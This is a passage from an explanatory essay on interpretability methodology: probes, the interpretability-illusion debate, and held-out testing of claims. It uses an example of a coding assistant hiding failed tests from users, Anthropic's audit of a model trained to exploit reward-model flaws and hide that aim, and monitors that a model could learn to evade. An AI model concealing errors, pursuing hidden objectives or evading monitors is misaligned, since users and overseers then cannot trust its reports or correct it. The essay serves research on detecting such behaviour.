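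Linear maps gave the right answer here, but they work only if the network stores the variables linearly. Other researchers have found concepts that networks store non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task. Flexible maps, however, do not fit everything in practice. For one algorithm in a different task, every kind of map scored about 50%, which the team thinks is because the maps had too little capacity.

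### Did the intervention find a pathway or create one?

Researchers also disagree about linear methods. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping activations along one direction can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

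y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third activation appears to produce the entire output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. If we run the network on x = 1, but replace the part of the activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on x = 3, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for x = 3 even though the third activation hasn't changed, because the difference in the first activation between the two runs has made the second nonzero.

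The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used a standard search method to train two directions that change which name the model prefers. One is in an MLP layer, and the other is in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Earlier research had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removes. A value above 100% means that the average preference reverses.

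| What the researcher swaps | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the relevant later components cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The team measured these effects on prompts whose names, objects, places and sentence patterns differed from those used to find the directions, so ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain them. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

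In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the test may rule out explanations that its own proponents accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but also credit their paper with advancing the field.

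The three-activation network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Its output can also be divided among the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which contribute x, −x and x. In this account, the supposedly illusory direction does carry the input, but another direction normally cancels its contribution. Both accounts describe the same arithmetic, so no experiment on this network could decide between them.

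Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example depend on the choice of axes, but reply that the same change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of directions that cancel so exactly.

Another point in the reply, according to Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation found this way can still help predict and control the model. The GPT-2 results support a claim about control, since changing this direction shifts the model's preference. But they don't show that the MLP layer normally passes on the position of the names. If it did, swapping the whole layer should weaken the correct answer, and it doesn't.

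### Is there one right explanation?

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, and that an explanation is right if it describes that algorithm. In the two-pathway case, their answer is {A, B}, because the network contains two copies of the input, and a circuit with only one describes a different network that happens to give the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion that would support this answer by requiring a causal justification for every component left out. The circuit {A} fails this criterion because setting B to 1 can change the output.

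Realists have difficulty getting the evidence they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they can recover the true algorithm only if the evidence singles it out, without requiring them to give up their view. In the XOR network, 159 placements passed the interchange tests, so those tests did not single one out. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also means that realists have to limit which alignment maps count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm, and there is no agreed way to choose the limit.

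For pragmatists, how good an explanation is depends on the question. If the question is what the two-pathway network will output for the next input, {A} is as good as {A, B}. If someone wants to prevent the network from outputting 1, {A} is misleading, because switching off A alone doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, but adds that once the researcher has fixed the question, the class of explanations and the measure of error, the data determine which explanation is best. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them, in this case by saying that either pathway is sufficient.

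Méloux and colleagues compare such ties to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison does not quite fit {A} and {B}, which make different predictions when someone sets a component by hand. A pragmatist who is content with {A} therefore has to be sure that nobody will later use it to answer questions about interventions.

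A third group chooses between explanations by simplicity and other explanatory virtues, the qualities that make a theory more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, develop this approach for interpretability, motivated partly by two published explanations of the same model that contradict each other. They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the score

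log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose that k counts the components in a circuit and the data come from ordinary runs of the two-pathway network. Then {A} and {B} both score −1, and {A, B} scores −2. The virtue leaves {A} and {B} tied, as before, and ranks {A, B} lower, although it is the only circuit that survives every intervention. If the data include the interventions in the table, {A, B} wins, but only because the new evidence includes observations to which {A} and {B} give a probability of zero, not because of the preference for simplicity.

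*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and states that no preference that treats A and B alike can select a single explanation. This is true if the choice is between {A} and {B}. But a preference for the most complete circuit also treats A and B alike, and it selects {A, B}. That preference is not much use in general, though, because it would always select the whole network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they combine several virtues, and a proof would give the right answer here. To prove that the output is 0 when X is 0, a researcher has to show that both A and B are 0. A proof that follows only A can guarantee the right output only when X is 1, so a proof of perfect accuracy has to include both pathways.

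## What train/test discipline should an interpretability claim follow?

Researchers can rarely prove that an explanation of a large model is correct, so they have to rely on tests. A test provides weaker evidence the more choices the researcher made after seeing the test data.

Suppose a researcher is studying a coding assistant with a sparse autoencoder. After reading some of the assistant's sessions, the researcher suspects that one feature is active whenever the model conceals an error. A sound test of this claim has six steps:

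1. State what the claim covers.
2. Set aside whole sources of data for the test, not a random selection of prompts.
3. Use only the remaining data, the development data, to choose the layer, the feature and the threshold.
4. Fix the result that will count as a pass.
5. Run the test once.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, next to the results of null models.

### Saying what the claim covers

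"Conceals an error" could mean many things, so the researcher defines it as a session in which the assistant ran a software test, the log shows that the test failed, and the assistant omits or denies the failure in its report to the user. This definition does not require intent, so the claim is about unreported failures rather than deception.

The claim that a feature is active whenever the model conceals an error rules out only missed cases. A feature that is always active would satisfy it, so the claim must also limit how often the feature is active in honest reports.

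*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives it leaves open. The claim in this example is predictive. To claim that the feature makes the model conceal errors, the researcher would also have to change the feature's activation and see whether the reports change.

### Splitting by source

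The sessions come from 40 software projects. In one project, nearly all the unreported failures might be database timeouts, so a feature that responds to timeouts would look like a concealment feature there. If the researcher splits the sessions at random, sessions from that project will end up in both the development data and the test set, and the timeout feature will pass the test. The researcher therefore puts 20 whole projects in the development data and the other 20 in the test set.

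The same reasoning applies to prompt templates, topics and names. Sutter and colleagues found that testing on new sentences revealed the maps' overfitting only when the names were also new.

No split can cover every difference. If all 40 projects are in Python, the test gives no evidence about Java. The researcher should hold out whatever will vary most between the test and the intended use, and narrow the claim where that is impossible.

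### Choosing on development data

The researcher can do anything with the 20 development projects, including reading every session and searching the whole dictionary. It helps to divide the projects again, so that the researcher can search for candidate features in some and compare the best few in others.

The threshold above which the feature counts as active is part of the explanation, so the researcher has to fix it at this stage too. Choosing a new threshold on the test data would hide failures such as the deception probe's threshold not transferring to trained lying.

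### How many cases does the test need?

If the feature misses a share p of all concealments, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A researcher who finds no failures in n independent cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the test set contains 150 concealments and the feature is active in all of them, it could still miss 2%. With one miss, the limit rises to about 3.1%. No sample can establish the word "whenever", so the researcher has to replace it with a rate.

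Suppose the claim passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The test set then needs at least 59 concealments, and with only 59 the feature can't miss any. With 150, it can miss two and still pass. A feature with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that larger test 81% of the time, and making a good feature pass more reliably would take even more concealments.

These figures assume independent cases, but the 150 concealments come from only 20 projects, and sessions in the same project resemble one another. In the extreme case, the feature works for all of a project's concealments or for none of them, so the test has only 20 independent cases. A perfect score is then consistent with failure in up to about 14% of projects. Adding sessions would lower this figure only if they came from new projects.

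### Running the test and reporting it

Suppose the feature misses three of the 150 concealments. It still fails the test despite being active in 98% of them, because a feature that misses 5% of concealments would do at least this well 5.5% of the time. The researcher may be tempted to change the pass mark or relabel one of the three sessions as not a concealment. Fixing the pass mark and the labels in advance rules this out. The researcher can still study the three sessions and revise the claim, but the 20 test projects then become development data, and the revised claim needs new test projects.

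Whether the feature passes or fails, the report should include what the same procedure finds when there is no real effect. To measure this, the researcher can shuffle the labels among the sessions in each project, search the entire dictionary again, and test the winning feature in the same way. Comparing the model with randomly initialized copies gives the p-value described earlier for probes. For a circuit, the researcher would also report how much it changes across bootstrap samples and reasonable settings.

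The feature can also be compared with a capable language model that reads the session but not the activations, as in the CHIVE study. If this language model catches every unreported failure, the feature may be of no use as a detector even if it tracks concealment perfectly.

### Why repeated looks wear out a test set

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who checks intermediate steps against the test data. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The training and test sets each had 10,000 examples. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size, chose the 500 with the largest training correlations, and predicted each label by a vote among them.

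The resulting classifier was more than 63% accurate on both the training set and the test set. About 5% of the variables, or 500, pass both filters by luck. In the test set, their correlation with the labels, in the direction of their votes, averages only about 0.015, but combining all 500 votes gives the right label 63% of the time. Someone would make the same mistake by checking thousands of autoencoder features against a test set, combining those that hold up, and reporting the combined score on the same set.

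The risk of overfitting depends on both the number of checks and whether earlier results influenced later checks. If the analyst had written down all the checks before seeing any results, an ordinary correction for multiple tests would be enough. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that n samples can support grows exponentially with n when the questions are fixed in advance, but only in proportion to n when each question depends on earlier answers.

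Dwork and colleagues explain part of this difference by counting bits. If the answers so far fit in k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ sets of answers the analyst could have seen, and so at most 2ᵏ analyses those answers could have led to. The bound for choosing among many explanations then applies with 2ᵏ in place of |E|, and the possible gap between the test score and the true score is

√[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

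An exact accuracy on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits, while a pass-or-fail result is one bit. The table gives the gap for 1,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05.

| What the researcher already knows about the test set | Bits | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 pass-or-fail results | 10 | 0.07 |
| 10 exact accuracies | 100 | 0.19 |
| 100 exact accuracies | 997 | 0.59 |

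These are worst cases, and a researcher who makes only small changes after each look at the test set will usually overfit much less. But the table is still a reason to have someone else hold the test set and report only whether the claim passed, which takes little effort.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the researcher's access to the test set. The researcher submits a quantity, such as a detector's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns only that the test average is similar. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the test average with some random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy test averages.

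The number of questions a researcher can then answer with the test set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels, though with settings looser than the proof requires.

Interpretability researchers can often avoid the problem more simply by generating new prompts and retiring the old ones. Thresholdout would be more useful when examples of a behaviour are hard to collect, such as real cases of concealment.

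### A benchmark with a private test set

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) builds this separation into a public benchmark for methods that find circuits and variables in language models. Each of its four main tasks has a training set for finding the explanation, a validation set for tuning the method, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set that only the organizers can see. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organizers score them.

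For indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. A method that has learned only how the model treats particular names should therefore do worse on the private sentences.

The private set for this task has 1,000 sentences, but the one for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects has only 50 questions. By the 3/n rule, a circuit that matched the model's answer on all 50 could still give a different answer on about 6% of new questions.

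*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop competition that used this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One score measures how far a circuit's preference for the right answer is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

Methods that worked on one model did not always work on another. One new method scored 0.02 (lower is better) on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5. Another method, which kept only edges whose effect had the same sign across bootstrap samples, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on this task in four models, about as well as the best earlier methods. On the multiple-choice task, it scored 0.07 with Gemma 2 but 0.45 with Llama 3.1, where an older and simpler method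 scored 0.09. A claim that a method works should therefore name the models and tasks it was tested on.

All the published circuit scores come from the private sets. They are sound estimates, but without matching public scores we cannot tell how much the teams overfitted the public data or how much harder the unfamiliar names made the task.

### Two studies that fixed their tests in advance

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer reflects what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

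The study divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. A fixed formula assigned each question to a set based on its identifier, so nobody could later move an inconvenient question to another set. The study's software ran the test analysis only on an explicit command, blocked repeated random seeds, and locked the test set after three seeds.

The main experiment looked for a direction in the activations that represents the option the expert named, and measured whether changing that direction altered the explanation. A claim passed only if this effect was distinguishable from zero. A null direction, fitted or drawn without the true labels, also had to have an effect close to zero and less than half as large.

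The separate test set changed one conclusion. In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice itself. The 95% interval, 0.0003 to 0.0035, excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and its interval included zero. Both effects were tiny, but someone who had used only the selection questions could have reported the first as real.

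The choice of null model also mattered. In Llama 3.2 3B, the direction had a clearly larger effect than a random direction that matched the general shape of the activations, and that comparison alone would have made the claim look well supported. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and used the same procedure to fit a new direction, the new direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect.

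In one of the four models, a different intervention met the criterion. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass, but adds that the intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one null direction did and twelve times as much as the other. The size of the change could therefore explain the result. The criterion did not account for size, and rewriting it afterwards would have defeated its purpose, so Eftekharizadeh was right to report both the pass and the difference in size.

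The split's one weakness is that questions of every type appear in all three sets, so the test shows whether a result holds for new questions of familiar types, but not whether it holds for new types.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) went further in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* by publishing numerical predictions. They studied a common mathematical mistake in which a model writes the wrong sign, plus or minus, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. They used 1,000 cases from five models to find the layers that write the sign and a direction that separates plus from minus, and kept another 2,253 cases for testing.

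Before testing each model, they recorded the test cases, the chosen layers, and six predictions with a pass mark for each in a public log of changes. They withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything, which left 29 predictions. Of these, 23 succeeded, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed.

Four of the near misses concern Gemma 3 27B. The plan specified layers 55 and 58, but the strongest effects in the test data were at layers 58 and 60. For example, the preference for the wrong sign was predicted to peak at layer 55 or later in at least half of the cases, but it did so in 43% and 40% of cases on the two tasks. The clear failure was for Qwen 2.5 72B, where the activations for plus and minus were in the opposite order from the prediction at both chosen layers.

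The plan included a prediction that an intervention would fail in Phi-4, and this was the most convincing success. Although Phi-4 had the most sharply located circuit of the five models, removing the sign direction was predicted to change at most 10% of its errors. It changed 4%, while the same kind of intervention changed 24% to 58% in four other models.

The total of 23 out of 29 is harder to interpret because some pass marks were stricter than others. A late peak had to occur in 80% of Phi-4's determinant problems but only 40% of Mistral Small's. The total also includes one prediction about Llama that the paper labels exploratory.

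The main text is less strict than the scorecard because many of its figures combine discovery and held-out cases. In Mistral Small, the intervention corrected 14 of 20 errors where the model wrongly wrote a plus in the discovery data, but only 7 of 18 in the held-out data. The main text reports the combined rate of 55% rather than the held-out rate of 39%. The samples are small, and some other rates were higher on held-out cases, but only the held-out rate is a fair estimate for new problems.

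The main text also describes Gemma's layers 58 and 60 as fixed on discovery data, but according to the appendix, the plan named layers 55 and 58, and held-out data pointed to 58 and 60. The Gemma results at these layers are therefore less secure than the results for the other models. Readers can find these problems only because the plan and the separate results are public.

### Blind audits

In these studies, the people who proposed the explanation also designed its test. In a blind audit, different teams do these two jobs. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The auditors cannot fit their explanation to the expected answer, and the team that trained the model can check whether they are right.

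Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. It trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, including by exploiting their known flaws, and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

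The result shows that auditors with enough access can find a planted objective, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could use the training data and the model's behaviour as well as sparse autoencoders. All four teams also examined the same model, so the exercise tested only one hidden objective. Estimating how often audits succeed would require many models with different objectives, including some with no hidden objective to measure false alarms.

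Karvonen and colleagues noted that training a model to have a planted objective leaves traces in its activations, so planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones.

### Objections

Some researchers worry that these rules would stifle exploration. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, calls preregistration too restrictive in general, because modern data analysis depends on trying something, looking at the result and trying again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its own standards.

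The six steps apply only when someone presents a result as established, so they don't restrict exploration. The researcher in the example can explore the development projects without any plan, and Eftekharizadeh abandoned two methods during development before settling on a third. A paper that ends with a promising but untested feature is acceptable if it calls the feature a hypothesis.

Some claims take more compute to test than others, but most null models require little. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations takes at most one extra run of the model, and bootstrap resampling can reuse stored activations. None of these methods requires retraining a large model.

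Labelled examples of rare behaviour can be hard to collect, and holding out half of them leaves fewer for finding the explanation. Collecting errors from a more accurate model takes more problems. Agarwal and colleagues needed 675 problems to collect 206 determinant sign errors from Qwen, but 4,050 to collect 218 from Gemma. A researcher with only 30 examples of a behaviour may reasonably use them all for exploration, but then has no evidence that the explanation generalizes.

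Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, has argued that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their practical use instead of scoring explanations directly. A method that helps people find bugs is valuable even if nobody can say whether its explanations are correct. A practical task also often has an obvious baseline, which is doing the task without the method.

But researchers also estimate usefulness from a sample. If they try 50 tools on one set of bugs and report the best, its advantage will probably shrink on new bugs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns that a test of usefulness without a null model or a measure of uncertainty can still produce false discoveries. Practical tests therefore need held-out tasks too. They also need a way to check whether the tool helped, which is easy for a bug that someone later fixes but difficult for a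 concealed error that nobody discovers.

### When the important cases are rare or unfamiliar

For safety claims, the 3/n rule is often the first obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one in a million cases of a dangerous behaviour, a researcher needs to test it on about three million independent cases of that behaviour without a miss. If the coding assistant conceals an error in one session out of 10,000, collecting the 59 concealments needed for a limit of 5% would take about 590,000 sessions, and someone would have to identify the concealments without relying on the feature.

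Researchers therefore stage the behaviour, which gives them a large sample but changes the kind of input. A perfect score on 3,000 staged concealments limits the miss rate to 0.1% for staged concealments but not for real ones, which come from a different source.

The rule also fails when someone is looking for exceptions. A user who tries thousands of prompts to get past a monitor is not drawing cases at random, so a failure rate of one in a million may offer little protection. Developers who train a model to avoid triggering a feature can create the same problem, because the model may learn to conceal errors without activating the feature. Any further training changes the network that the explanation describes, so the claim needs a new test.

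Several kinds of evidence can partly fill this gap. Researchers can stage the behaviour in many ways and hold some of them out entirely for testing, as some of the deception studies did. They can have a separate team search for failures, and count the claim as stronger only if that team had enough time and access to find them. If an intervention shows that the model needs the feature to conceal an error, researchers have a reason to expect the link to hold in new settings, though this argument can fail if the model has redundant pathways. After release, they can check a random sample of sessions in which the feature was silent, since checking only sessions in which it fired would never reveal a miss.

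Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test means that the tested pathway is "not established", never that the model has no such pathway. By the same reasoning, a session in which the feature does not activate is evidence of an honest report only to the extent that the feature has detected concealments of that kind before.
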